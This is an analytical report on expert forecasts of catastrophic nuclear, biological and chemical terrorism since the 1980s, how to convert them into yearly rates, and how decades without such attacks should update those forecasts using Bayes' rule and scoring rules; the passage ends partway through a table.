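# How much to update on decades without catastrophic WMD terrorism

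## What was predicted, and what has happened since

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. A radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Since the early 1980s, scholars, officials and expert panels have warned that terrorists would soon obtain or use WMD, and several gave a date and a probability. No non-state actor has ever killed a thousand or more people in an attack with one of these weapons, which is how this report defines catastrophic WMD terrorism. Many writers use the phrase more loosely.

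The best-known forecast came from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former US assistant secretary of defense. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), Allison wrote that if governments kept doing what they were doing, a nuclear terrorist attack on America was "more likely than not in the decade ahead". No such attack happened in that decade. Allison may have overrated the danger, but the estimate could also have been sound, since an event with a 51% chance fails to happen 49% of the time. Governments also took further action after 2004, which may have lowered the odds. AI developers and governments now estimate the risk of attack partly from tests of what AI systems can help a person do, so they too need to know how much the decades without a catastrophic attack count against their estimates.

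### The dated forecasts

Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist who later won a Nobel prize, had made a similar prediction in 1982. His article opened by saying that an organisation other than a national government might acquire a few nuclear weapons in the 1980s or, failing that, in the 1990s. Robert Farley reproduces this opening in a blog post also called *Nuclear Terrorism*, along with a comment Schelling made on it in 2011. Schelling was predicting acquisition, not use. He also hedged with the word "may", though he later admitted to having "sounded pretty firm about the 90's".

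Allison's forecast exists in several versions. In the book, the target is America. In *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?*, an opinion article published in The Washington Times in April 2008, Allison set the deadline at 2014 and made the forecast conditional on all governments staying "on autopilot", doing neither more nor less than they were doing at the time. *Nuclear Terrorism* (Allison 2018), an article with the same main title as the book, described the 2004 estimate as one about a nuclear bomb going off anywhere in the world. A bomb going off anywhere is more likely than one going off in America, so at the same odds the later version is a weaker claim.

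Allison also bet $51 against $49 from more sceptical colleagues that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur before 31 December 2014. A bet at those odds breaks even at a probability of 51%, which puts a number on "more likely than not". Allison lost the bets but stands by the estimate, and the 2018 article gives a new one, a 51% or higher chance that terrorists would carry out a nuclear attack somewhere in the world before the end of 2024. He says the new figure was a gut judgement, made after reviewing what had raised and lowered the risk since 2004.

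Senator Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, put similar questions to 85 experts in late 2004 and early 2005. They included former defense secretary William Cohen, former CIA director James Woolsey, and Allison himself. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, collected passages in which later writers cite the results. The mean estimate for a nuclear attack within ten years was 29.2% and the median was 20%, because a minority of high answers raised the mean. The means for a major biological or chemical attack were close to the nuclear one, and the mean and median for a radiological attack were both 40%. In his summary, Lugar put the combined risk of any WMD attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten.

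The nuclear question in the Lugar survey covered attacks by governments as well as by terrorists. Although 79% of the respondents thought terrorists were the more likely attackers, some of the 29.2% still applies to states. Accounts of the survey also differ on where the attack would happen. Most of those that Baxter and colleagues collected put it somewhere in the world, but Edieal Pinker, in a 2005 paper, read the same numbers as the odds of an attack on the United States.

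In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress the year before and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. The commission judged that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world within about five years, and that they were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* quotes the prediction with its deadline and adds that the text of the report arguably did not substantiate it. Press coverage tended to drop the prediction's opening clause, which *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* preserves: "Unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". That clause makes the prediction a conditional forecast, one that applies only if a stated condition holds. Allison's "autopilot" makes his prediction conditional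 too.

The most recent large exercise is a Delphi study of bioweapons experts that Boddie and colleagues published in *Science* in 2015. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, see one another's answers and can then revise their own. According to an Ars Technica article, *Risk* (2015), the 59 participants included past and present US officials, academics and people from industry. They estimated the chance that a biological attack would affect at least 100 people within ten years. The average estimate was 57.5%, but answers ranged from 1% to 100% even after participants had seen what the others thought, so the average does not reflect a consensus. Participants with a background in biology gave lower estimates than the rest.

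| Forecast | Wording or figure | Event | Place | Deadline | As given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling, 1982 | "may acquire a few nuclear weapons" | A non-governmental organisation acquires nuclear weapons | Unspecified | The 1980s; "If not in the 1980's, then in the 1990's" | Farley |
| Allison, 2004 | "more likely than not", if governments keep doing what they are doing | Nuclear terrorist attack | America in the book; anywhere in the 2018 restatement | 2014 | Allison; The Washington Times |
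| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear: mean 29.2%, median 20%. Biological: mean 32.6%. Chemical: mean 30.5%. Radiological: mean and median 40% | An attack of the given kind | "somewhere in the world" | Ten years, to 2015 | Baxter and colleagues |
| Graham-Talent commission, 2008 | "more likely than not", unless the world acts decisively | Use of any WMD in a terrorist attack | "somewhere in the world" | "by the end of 2013" | *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* |
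| Boddie and colleagues, 2015 | Mean 57.5%, answers from 1% to 100% | Biological attack affecting at least 100 people | Unspecified | Ten years, to 2025 | *Risk* |
| Allison, 2018 | "51 percent or higher" | Successful nuclear terrorist attack | "somewhere in the world" | "before the end of 2024" | Allison |

Others held similar views. Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, told Congress in March 2007 that he put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% per year. Allison reports this in a Washington Times article, which also cites a model by his Harvard colleague Matthew Bunn that put the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack at 29% over ten years. In 2008 the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg wrote in the New York Times that many proliferation experts put the chance of terrorists detonating a nuclear weapon in the United States as high as 50% within ten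 years. Goldberg's own estimate was 10% to 20%, because "I am an optimist" (quoted in Kocher, *How Likely Is Nuclear Terrorism?*).

### The attacks on record

Every deadline in the table has passed. No terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon, none is publicly known to have acquired one, and no dirty bomb has killed anybody. Non-state groups have, however, used both chemical and biological weapons.

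The most serious case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attack killed 13 people on the usual count and injured far more. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists it among attacks with over a thousand casualties, counting both dead and injured. The cult had money, time and a wish to kill on a large scale, but its biological work failed. It carried out several anthrax attacks in Japan in 1993 without killing anyone, according to MIT Technology Review. *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (Clarke, 1999), written from the White House, mentions a failed attempt to use biological weapons against Americans in Japan.

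Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001 and made 17 others ill. For a while, many people took them as proof that the catastrophic scenarios were realistic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disputes this because the anthrax appears to have come from a US biodefence laboratory, whose capabilities were far beyond anything a terrorist group could build. If that is right, the letters are evidence about insiders with access to a state programme, but weak evidence about what an outside group could make for itself.

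In Iraq, insurgents loaded chlorine onto vehicle bombs in 2006 and 2007. Islamic State later used basic chemical weapons, including in the battle for Mosul, but could not inflict significant casualties with them, according to the Bangkok Post's *the next super weapon could be biological*. None of these attacks killed anywhere near a thousand people. Anyone scoring the Graham-Talent prediction has to decide whether a crude chlorine bomb counts as a "weapon of mass destruction", which it arguably does.

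Counts of biological incidents depend on what the compilers include. In CTC Sentinel's *The Biological Threat* (2022), Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek found 38 cases involving biological weapons among the more than 200,000 events in the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2019, or 0.02%. That database covers actual and attempted attacks. A second, which also includes plots and attempts to acquire an agent, held 107 bioterrorist incidents when its compilers last updated it in 2017. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a third list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 letters caused any deaths. Many entries in such lists are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody.

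The frequency of "bioterrorism" depends almost entirely on how severe an event must be to count. Incidents of any size have occurred roughly once a year. On the third list, only one incident in four decades caused deaths, and none killed a thousand people. The Delphi study by Boddie and colleagues set its threshold at 100 people affected. In 1984, followers of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella, sickening some 750 people but killing nobody. An attack like that would have met the study's threshold several times over without being a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, yet no publicly known attack of that size occurred in the ten years after the study came out.

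Experts have also forecast smaller attacks. In a research project that Ackerman described in 2014, futurists and biosecurity experts gave probabilities that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) proposes checking their accuracy by adding up the probabilities to get the expected number of attacks, then comparing that with the actual number, which was apparently one.

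The lack of large attacks with ordinary weapons in the United States has also been a surprise. Allison writes that just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a person could have got odds of 1000 to 1 on a bet that no terrorist attack would kill more than 100 people in the country over the next 16 years. He attributes this to terrorists having plenty of motive, means and opportunity but lacking the organisational capability to turn them into a working operation. He also admits some doubt about whether analysts understand the fundamentals of the problem.

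### "Something needs to be explained!"

Schelling was more curious about the absence of nuclear terrorism than most forecasters are. In 2011 he noted that no terrorist organisation had acquired a nuclear weapon as far as anyone knew, and he thought "we'd know by now". He had known many specialists at the time of the original article and could not recall one who found his expectation outlandish, so he said that something needs to be explained.

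Schelling's explanation has two parts. The first lists the steps a group would have to complete to get nuclear material and turn it into a weapon, any of which can fail. The second is about what a group would do with a finished bomb. In a passage in the blog post *Schelling on nuclear terrorism* (2011), he imagines the builders, isolated for months, talking every evening about what the bomb is good for. He expects them to conclude that exploding it over a city would "waste" it, and that they would gain more by announcing themselves as a nuclear power and bargaining. The 1982 forecast was about acquiring a bomb, so only the first part bears on it.

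Most of the difficulties that Schelling listed in 2011 were not new discoveries, and Farley asks why none of the knowledgeable people of 1982 thought of them. He does not suspect bad faith in this case, and admits that he would probably have found the claim plausible himself. If he is right, the specialists erred less because they lacked facts than because they weighed them badly. They could see that each step was possible, but paid too little attention to how likely a group was to complete all of them. The same habit could affect any estimate, for any weapon, that moves from "terrorists could do this" to "terrorists will probably do this".

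### Turning a forecast into a yearly rate

A warning about the next five years and a warning about the next ten are hard to compare as they stand. It helps to convert both into a yearly rate, written λ (the Greek letter lambda), which is the expected number of attacks per year. If the rate is constant and one attack does not make another more or less likely, the chance of no attack in T years is exp(−λT). A forecaster who gives a probability P to at least one attack leaves 1 − P for none. Setting the two equal and solving gives

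λ = −ln(1 − P) / T

Allison's 51% in ten years gives an annual rate of λ = −ln(0.49)/10 = 0.071, or about 7% a year. Dividing 51% by ten gives 5.1%, which is too low. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in the decade would be 40%, because some decades would have more than one attack. The lowest whole percentage consistent with the Graham-Talent commission's forecast is 51% in five years, which gives λ = −ln(0.49)/5 = 0.143, or about 14% a year. On that reading, the commission's annual rate was twice Allison's, because it gave the same odds over half the time.

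| Forecast | Probability and period | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Allison 2004, nuclear | 51% in 10 years | 7.1% |
| Lugar survey, nuclear, mean | 29.2% in 10 years | 3.5% |
| Lugar survey, nuclear, median | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% |
| Lugar survey, radiological | 40% in 10 years | 5.1% |
| Graham-Talent 2008, any WMD | 51% in 5 years | 14.3% |
| Boddie and colleagues 2015, biological, mean | 57.5% in 10 years | 8.6% |
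| Allison 2018, nuclear | 51% in 7 years | 10.2% |

Allison's 2018 forecast, in the last row, implies a higher annual risk than the one he proposed before the first quiet decade. He presented the forecast as a second toss of the same coin, covering 2015 to 2024, but he was assessing the risk as of the end of 2017, when three of the ten years had already passed without an attack. Taken literally, a 51% chance of an attack before the end of 2024 required a risk of about 10% a year over the remaining seven years.

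Lugar's respondents were more consistent. Their median for five years was 10%, which also comes to a little over 2% a year, so the typical expert seems to have had a steady rate in mind. Rates derived from averages still call for some caution, because a respondent who answers 100%, as at least one did in the Delphi study, implies an infinite rate, which an average of probabilities can't represent.

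The formula can also convert a yearly chance of attack into the chance over a longer period. Allison borrows an illustration from the investor Warren Buffett. If the chance of an attack is 10% each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 99.5%. If the yearly chance is 1%, there is a 60.5% chance of no attack in that time.

### How quiet years count as evidence

Years without a catastrophic attack are evidence about the rate of such attacks, and the usual way to weigh that evidence is Bayes' rule. A prior is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the posterior is the probability after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

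Suppose someone in 2004 thought the yearly rate of nuclear terrorism was either 7.1%, as Allison's forecast implies, or 1%, and found the two equally credible. The probability of ten years without an attack is 49% at the higher rate and about 90% at the lower, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.85 in favour of the lower rate. Ten years without an attack would therefore raise that person's credence in the lower rate from 50% to about 65% and leave about 35% for Allison's, a real but rather small shift.

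Garwin's estimate does much worse on the same calculation. At 20% a year, the chance of ten years without the predicted attack is only about 11%, and that outcome is more than eight times as likely at 1% a year. Someone who began the decade thinking the two figures equally likely would end it nearly 90% confident in the lower one.

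## Scoring a forecast whose event did not happen

Those calculations assume that none of the predicted events happened. Checking that assumption requires resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding what counts as the event. Forecasting websites publish these rules with each question, but most people who warned of WMD terrorism wrote none. Readers have to infer the rules from the wording of the forecast, which can sometimes be read in more than one way.

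### What would have counted

Allison's main argument was that nuclear terrorism was inevitable on the current path. That claim has no deadline, so no number of years without an attack could prove it wrong, and only his ten-year probability can be scored. He added that probability to the book late. Allison recalls that several referees expected policymakers to ask how likely an attack was now, and that he put in "more likely than not" at their urging.

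Allison later changed his forecast from an attack on America to one anywhere in the world. Neither happened, since no terrorist set off a nuclear bomb anywhere, but the later wording makes his miss smaller. Suppose he had given 51% to an attack on America and expected half of all nuclear terrorist attacks to happen there. The worldwide yearly rate would then be twice 7.1%, and the chance of at least one attack somewhere in the decade would be 76%. A decade with no attack anywhere would have had a 24% chance, instead of the 49% implied by applying his 51% to the whole world, so it would count about twice as heavily against him.

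The terms of Allison's bets, as he reports them, were looser still. He bet on "an act of nuclear terrorism", and his own article also discusses dirty bombs and attacks on nuclear power plants. If someone had killed a few people with a dirty bomb in 2012, Allison and his colleagues could have disagreed about who had won. No such attack occurred, so the vagueness did not affect the result. Exact wording can matter even in a bet between friends. In Econlib (2024), a blogger describes winning a bet he had forgotten. He had already given the loser his address for the cheque when he noticed a clause at the end which meant that the loser owed him nothing.

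Schelling's 1982 article can't be scored, because "may acquire" is not a probability and a group could acquire a weapon without anyone finding out. The Lugar survey gives clear misses for nuclear weapons, but its chemical question is harder to score because it concerned a "major" attack. The chlorine bombs in Iraq were used well within the survey's ten-year period, so the outcome depends on whether they count as major.

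### The commission's "weapon of mass destruction"

The Graham-Talent commission's deadline was the end of 2013, and on a literal reading, two events that year could make its prediction come true. In April, two brothers set off pressure-cooker bombs at the Boston Marathon, killing three people. Federal prosecutors charged the surviving brother with using a weapon of mass destruction, a term that covers ordinary bombs in US criminal law. That same spring, letters containing ricin, a poison made from castor beans, were mailed to President Obama and other officials. They killed nobody, but ricin is a biological toxin and the senders meant to do harm.

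The best guide to what the commissioners meant is *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism*, a report card that the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism issued in January 2010. It repeats the forecast, including the comparison between biological and nuclear weapons, which would make little sense if pressure-cooker bombs counted as WMD. The commissioners based the forecast partly on the worldwide spread of nuclear material and biological technology, and they expected an attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies".

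Like the Boston bombs, the ricin letters clearly don't fit that description. The commissioners wrote that luck might spare the country, for example if an attack went so badly wrong that it did little damage, as had just happened with the attempt to bomb a Detroit-bound airliner on Christmas Day 2009. Since they regarded a botched attack as a lucky escape from what they predicted, such an attack can hardly count as fulfilling the prediction.

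Another reason to reject the literal readings is that they make an alarming forecast trivial. Terrorists set off bombs somewhere in the world almost every day, so under the legal definition the event was certain, and "more likely than not" was far too low an estimate. Counting the ricin letters as a success has the same problem. Small biological incidents are rarer than bombings, but at roughly one a year, the chance of at least one in five years is over 99%.

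| Reading of "weapon of mass destruction" | Did terrorists use one by the end of 2013? | What the forecast then amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Any bomb, as in US criminal law | Yes, many times, including in Boston | A badly underconfident forecast of a certainty |
| Any biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent, however small the attack | Arguably yes, in the ricin letters | An underconfident forecast of a near-certainty |
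| A biological or nuclear weapon used with grave effect | No | A bold forecast that missed |

The commissioners wrote the fuller description in January 2010, thirteen months after the forecast. Almost four of the five years still lay ahead, so they had no failed prediction to rescue, and the description made the forecast harder to fulfil. The third reading is the fair one, and under that reading the forecast did not come true.

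### A bet on a million casualties

A carefully worded forecast can still have an unclear result. In 2017 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, made a bet with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The science writer Matt Ridley quotes him as explaining that a "bioerror" has the same effect as a terrorist attack but comes from a mistake. The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. The loser would give $400 to charity.

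The prediction had a number, a time limit and a deadline, which made it more specific than Allison's or the commission's. By Ridley's figures, Covid-19 had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December, so the toll passed Rees's threshold on deaths alone. But the terms did not provide for an event of the right size whose cause nobody could establish. Rees was right if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan and wrong if it passed to people from animals. In April 2020, when the death toll stood at 211,533, the musician and writer Bob Ostertag was already asking on his blog whether the pandemic was a bioerror or the result of growing human populations pressing on the habitats of other species.

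UnHerd reported in 2021 that the bet had expired but nobody had settled it. That June, Rees (2021) wrote about it in the New Statesman, in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, under the question of whether it was time to decide a winner. In *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, Pinker (2024) says he and Rees quickly agreed that a laboratory origin for Covid-19 would mean a win for Rees, and that the early consensus for an animal origin was too weak to settle the matter. Pinker calls the original bet "too-vague-to-settle".

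In 2022 they adopted a substitute test. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven listed public health agencies had stated that Covid more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Pinker says they took the test from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A question there with the same threshold and deadline, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (Metaculus, 2020), resolved "No" on 2 January 2025, so Pinker won under the agreed test.

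That result is very weak evidence about the origin of the virus. Ridley, who believes the virus leaked from a laboratory, reviewed the eleven agencies in December 2024. Most had taken no position, he expected the Chinese agency and the World Health Organization never to blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed. Metaculus forecasters ended up giving "Yes" a 1% chance. The agencies would almost certainly have stayed silent whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, so their silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Pinker told Ridley that he expected to win, and in the same message put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6.

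Later in January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin for Covid-19 more likely, with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency based this on fresh analysis of existing intelligence instead of new evidence, that it still considered both origins plausible, and that officials think the question may never be resolved. The CIA is not a public health agency, so an earlier announcement would not have helped Rees. In August 2026 the Astral Codex Ten blogger disclosed in *Open Thread 446* that he had won $250,000 by betting that two more years of evidence would not lead superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, to favour a laboratory leak when polled. The latest poll favoured a natural origin at about the same rate as before. He admitted that he had bet at least as much because decisive new evidence rarely appears so long after an event as because of the merits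 of the case.

Forecasting sites can leave a question unscored when its outcome is unclear. Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) was about whether such a body would find, before June 2022, that the virus came from a laboratory in Hubei. The 205 forecasters gave this a 37% chance, and the site resolved the question as "Ambiguous", so nobody received a score. Rees and Pinker could have treated their bet the same way. They instead chose a test that was certain to produce a winner, even though it measured something other than what they had bet on.

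Rees's bet covered both attacks and accidents, so he could have won because of an accident alone. Even a proven laboratory leak would not count as terrorism, so the bet does not belong in a record of forecasts about attackers.

### Forecasts with an escape clause

If the world did act decisively, the commission's prediction did not apply, and the absence of an attack does not count against it. Forecasters usually score a conditional forecast when its condition holds and void it otherwise. Nobody can say for sure whether this condition held, because the commission never defined "decisively".

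A reader who is unsure can still work out how much a quiet period counts. For example, one forecast might give a 51% chance of an attack if governments fail to act, while a rival forecast gives 1% whatever governments do. Without the condition, the chance of a quiet period is 49% under the first forecast and 99% under the rival. A quiet period therefore favors the rival by a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.49, or about 2.0.

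Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the condition lapsed because governments did act, and that the risk of an attack in that case was 10%. The chance of a quiet period under the forecast becomes

0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.695

and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.99 / 0.695, or about 1.4. The clause removes a good part of the evidence against the forecast and leaves some of it standing. It also makes the forecast much less alarming than the headline figure. Taking both branches together, the chance of an attack is only 30.5%. A forecaster can't warn the public with the 51% and then accept judgement on the 30.5%.

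The ratio depends on how likely the lapse was. If that probability was 25%, the ratio is about 1.7. If governments certainly acted, it is 1.1, because the forecast and the rival then predicted nearly the same thing.

The lack of an attack is some evidence that governments acted decisively. In the example, the quiet period raises the probability of a lapse from 50% to about 65% on the forecaster's own assumptions. But the ratio of 1.4 already includes that effect. Someone who raises the probability of a lapse because nothing happened, and then uses the higher figure to excuse the forecast, counts the same quiet years twice. Any further adjustment needs evidence about the condition other than the lack of an attack.

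The 2010 report card is such evidence, and the commission's leaders produced it without knowing how the forecast would turn out. They gave the US government 17 grades for its progress on their recommendations: four As, four Bs, four Cs, one D, three Fs and one "incomplete", for policy towards Pakistan. An F meant the government had taken no action or paid no attention. One F was for the ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, which they called the most significant failure. They cited an estimate that medical countermeasures required $3.4 billion a year and noted that the 2010 budget provided less than a tenth of that. The other two Fs were for congressional oversight and for recruiting national security experts. Two of the As were for completing a review of laboratory security and a strategy for tracing biological attacks to their source.

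The commission also wrote that the risk had continued to grow since the forecast. This suggests it thought the world had not yet acted decisively, at least against biological weapons, which it considered the more likely threat. It was less critical of efforts on nuclear weapons and credited President Obama with trying to change the trend. Anyone who defends the forecast by invoking its escape clause must therefore argue that most of the decisive action came after January 2010.

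The report card can't settle the issue, because it covers only fourteen of about sixty months and grades the United States, while the clause refers to the world community. Several grades are for the response to an attack, which would mainly reduce deaths, although the commission argued that a good response also deters attackers. Still, the report card is a reason to put the probability of a lapse during the first part of the period well below 50%. A reader who settles on 25% for the whole period would count the miss at about 1.7 to 1 against the forecast.

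The commission also said the attack might not come because outside forces might make the hostile groups more benign. The escape clause does not cover this case. If al-Qaeda lost interest in biological weapons for reasons of its own, the forecast's condition still held and the attack did not follow, so the forecast counts as a miss.

Allison could have used the condition in the same way to declare his own forecast for 2004 to 2014 void, since his 2018 article describes thousands of preventive actions. American forces and their allies had killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. The number of countries holding material usable in nuclear weapons had fallen from 38 in 2009 to 24 by the last Nuclear Security Summit in 2016. He defended the forecast instead, and he had already paid his bets, which by his account had a deadline but no condition.

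That excuse does not apply to his second forecast. Allison weighed the preventive work against developments that had raised the risk, including North Korea's nuclear tests and the end of nuclear security cooperation between the United States and Russia. He judged that the two roughly cancelled out, so his new 51% already accounts for the work done by the end of 2017. Only later action could excuse the miss, and he did not make the forecast conditional on any.

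### Two ways to keep score

Once it is clear that an event did not happen, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a number. The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a forecast of 51% and no attack, the score is 0.51², or 0.260. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Allison gave 49% to no attack, so his logarithmic score is −ln(0.49), or 0.713. Lower is better for both scores.

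| Probability given to the event | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, no event | Brier, if it had happened | Logarithmic, if it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 4.605 |
| 29.2% (Lugar survey, nuclear mean) | 0.085 | 0.345 | 0.501 | 1.231 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 51% (Allison) | 0.260 | 0.713 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 57.5% (Boddie and colleagues, mean) | 0.331 | 0.856 | 0.181 | 0.553 |
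| 89.3% (Garwin's 20% a year, over ten years) | 0.797 | 2.231 | 0.012 | 0.114 |

Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q. Exaggerating the danger or playing it down therefore makes the expected score worse. A bet doesn't give people the same incentive to state their exact probability. Allison's $51 against $49 shows only that he thought the chance was at least 51%. Someone certain of an attack would have accepted the same terms and lost the same $51, and someone betting against him would have won the same amount whether they thought the chance was 45% or zero.

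The rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. In the study by Boddie and colleagues, at least one expert put the chance of a biological attack at 100%. If no such attack occurred, that expert gets a Brier score of 1, the maximum, and an infinite logarithmic score, because the forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of zero.

The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is also the logarithm of the likelihood ratio used in Bayes' rule, which measures how far the evidence favours one forecaster over the other. For Allison and a rival who said 1%, the difference is 0.713 − 0.010 = 0.703. Raising e to that power gives a likelihood ratio of 2.02.

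A dispute over what happened can affect a forecast's score more than anything else. Someone who gave Rees's prediction a 5% chance in 2017 would get an excellent Brier score of 0.0025 if Covid came from animals, but a terrible 0.9025 if it came from a laboratory. With Pinker's 0.6 probability of a laboratory origin, the expected score is about 0.54, which matches neither outcome and mostly reflects doubt about Covid's origin.

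### Why one miss can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated

Allison scored 0.01 worse than someone who knew nothing about terrorism and answered 50%. A forecaster who was exactly right that the probability was 51% would have an expected Brier score of 0.51 × 0.240 + 0.49 × 0.260, or 0.250. Allison's 0.260 is therefore very close to what a perfect forecaster of that event should expect, and the score would have been just as close if the event had happened. The rival who said 1% scored far better, but one result isn't enough to tell whether the rival knew more or would have scored very badly in another decade.

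Calibration is the match between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the events occur. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 51% happen about 51% of the time. A single event either happens or doesn't, so one outcome can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Over a hundred separate forecasts at 51%, the share that came true would usually fall within about ten percentage points of the events' true probability, which is close enough to expose a forecaster who gave 51% to events with a 20% chance. Nobody has made a hundred separate forecasts of nuclear terrorism, and at one forecast per decade it would take a thousand years.

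Combining the famous warnings does not solve this problem. Allison's first forecast, the Lugar survey and the commission's prediction all missed, but the three misses mostly reflect the same quiet period, because the commission's five years fall entirely inside the ten years of each of the others. Multiplying the chances of a miss, 49%, 70.8% and 49%, gives a 17% chance of all three failing, which would be right if the forecasts covered three separate periods. The forecasters also overlapped, since Allison answered Lugar's survey and the report card lists him among the original members of the commission.

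Allison writes that whether the odds are 51% or 15% is not the central point, since an attack would be devastating and prevention is cheap. That may be a sound argument for prevention, but the difference matters for scoring. If no attack happens, a 15% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0225, less than a tenth of the score for a 51% forecast.

### The weighted coin

In 2018 Allison defended his first forecast by comparing it to a coin weighted to land heads 51% of the time. If the coin lands tails, he writes, one can statistically conclude "very little", because that happens in 49 of every 100 tosses. The chance of two tails in a row is still about 1 in 4. He says it would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without a nuclear attack to show that his estimate was wrong. He compares this to the years of good results needed to prove that a star investor really had a 60% chance of picking the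 right stocks.

The coin comparison assumes that the 51% figure is right, which is what it is supposed to defend. If everyone already knows that a coin has a 51% chance of heads, no run of tails should change anyone's mind about it. But nobody knows the weighting for nuclear terrorism, so testing the 51% figure requires comparing that coin with one weighted differently.

A rival forecaster might put the chance of an attack at 1% per decade. A quiet decade has a 49% chance under Allison's estimate and 99% under the rival's, so each one multiplies the odds in the rival's favour by about 2.02.

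| Quiet decades in a row | Chance at 51% per decade | Chance at 1% per decade | Odds in favour of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 99% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 2 | 24% | 98% | 4.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 12% | 97% | 8.2 to 1 |
| 4 | 6% | 96% | 16.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 3% | 95% | 33.7 to 1 |

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes ln(20) / ln(2.02) = 4.26 decades, or about 43 years. A conventional significance test gives nearly the same answer. Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if the observed result had less than a 5% chance under it, and if the chance of an attack is 51% per decade, the chance of no attack drops below 5% after about 42 years. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 65 years. "A lifetime" reasonably describes that wait, so Allison is right about how long proof would take.

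Less extreme forecasts take even longer to distinguish from 51%. The median expert in the Lugar survey put the chance at 20% over ten years, and it would take about 61 years without an attack to favour that figure over 51% by 20 to 1. For a forecast of 45%, it would take around 260 years. A working lifetime without an attack can therefore separate "more likely than not" from "almost never", but it can't show whether the chance was slightly above or slightly below even.

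He is wrong, however, if he means that the quiet decade was no evidence about his forecast. A person who initially found Allison and the 1% rival equally credible should give the rival a 67% chance of being right after one quiet decade and 80% after two. Even someone who began 90% sure that Allison was right should be down to about 82% after the first and 69% after the second. Allison wrote after one quiet decade. His second deadline passed at the end of 2024, so by his own way of counting there have now been two.

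The evidence seems weak partly because a forecast close to even odds also gives a probability of nearly half to the event not happening. If terrorists had set off a nuclear bomb between 2004 and 2014, the odds would have shifted by a factor of 51 towards Allison's forecast and away from the 1% rival. The decade without one shifted them by only a factor of 2 the other way.

A 2-to-1 update should still lower the next estimate somewhat, unless something else has raised the risk. Allison's 2018 article lists nine developments that reduced the danger and nine that increased it. Neither list includes the ten years without an attack, and the new forecast was again 51%.

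## Updating the yearly probability after quiet years

Comparing Allison's forecast with one rival shows which of the two a quiet decade supports, but it doesn't produce a new estimate of the risk. That requires assigning a probability to each of several possible yearly rates, updating those probabilities as quiet years pass, and averaging the rates using the probabilities as weights.

### Three possible rates

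Suppose someone in 2004 considered three yearly rates of nuclear terrorism: the 7.1% that Allison's forecast implies, 1%, and 0.1%. They had no reason to prefer any of the three, so they gave each a weight of one third, for an average of 2.7%.

As of 2026, there have been 22 years without an attack. The chance of such a run is exp(−22λ). Each new weight is the starting weight multiplied by this chance, then rescaled so that the weights add up to one.

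| Yearly rate | Weight in 2004 | Chance of 22 quiet years | Weight in 2026 | Share of the 2026 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | 33% | 21% | 10% | 0.75 points |
| 1% | 33% | 80% | 40% | 0.40 points |
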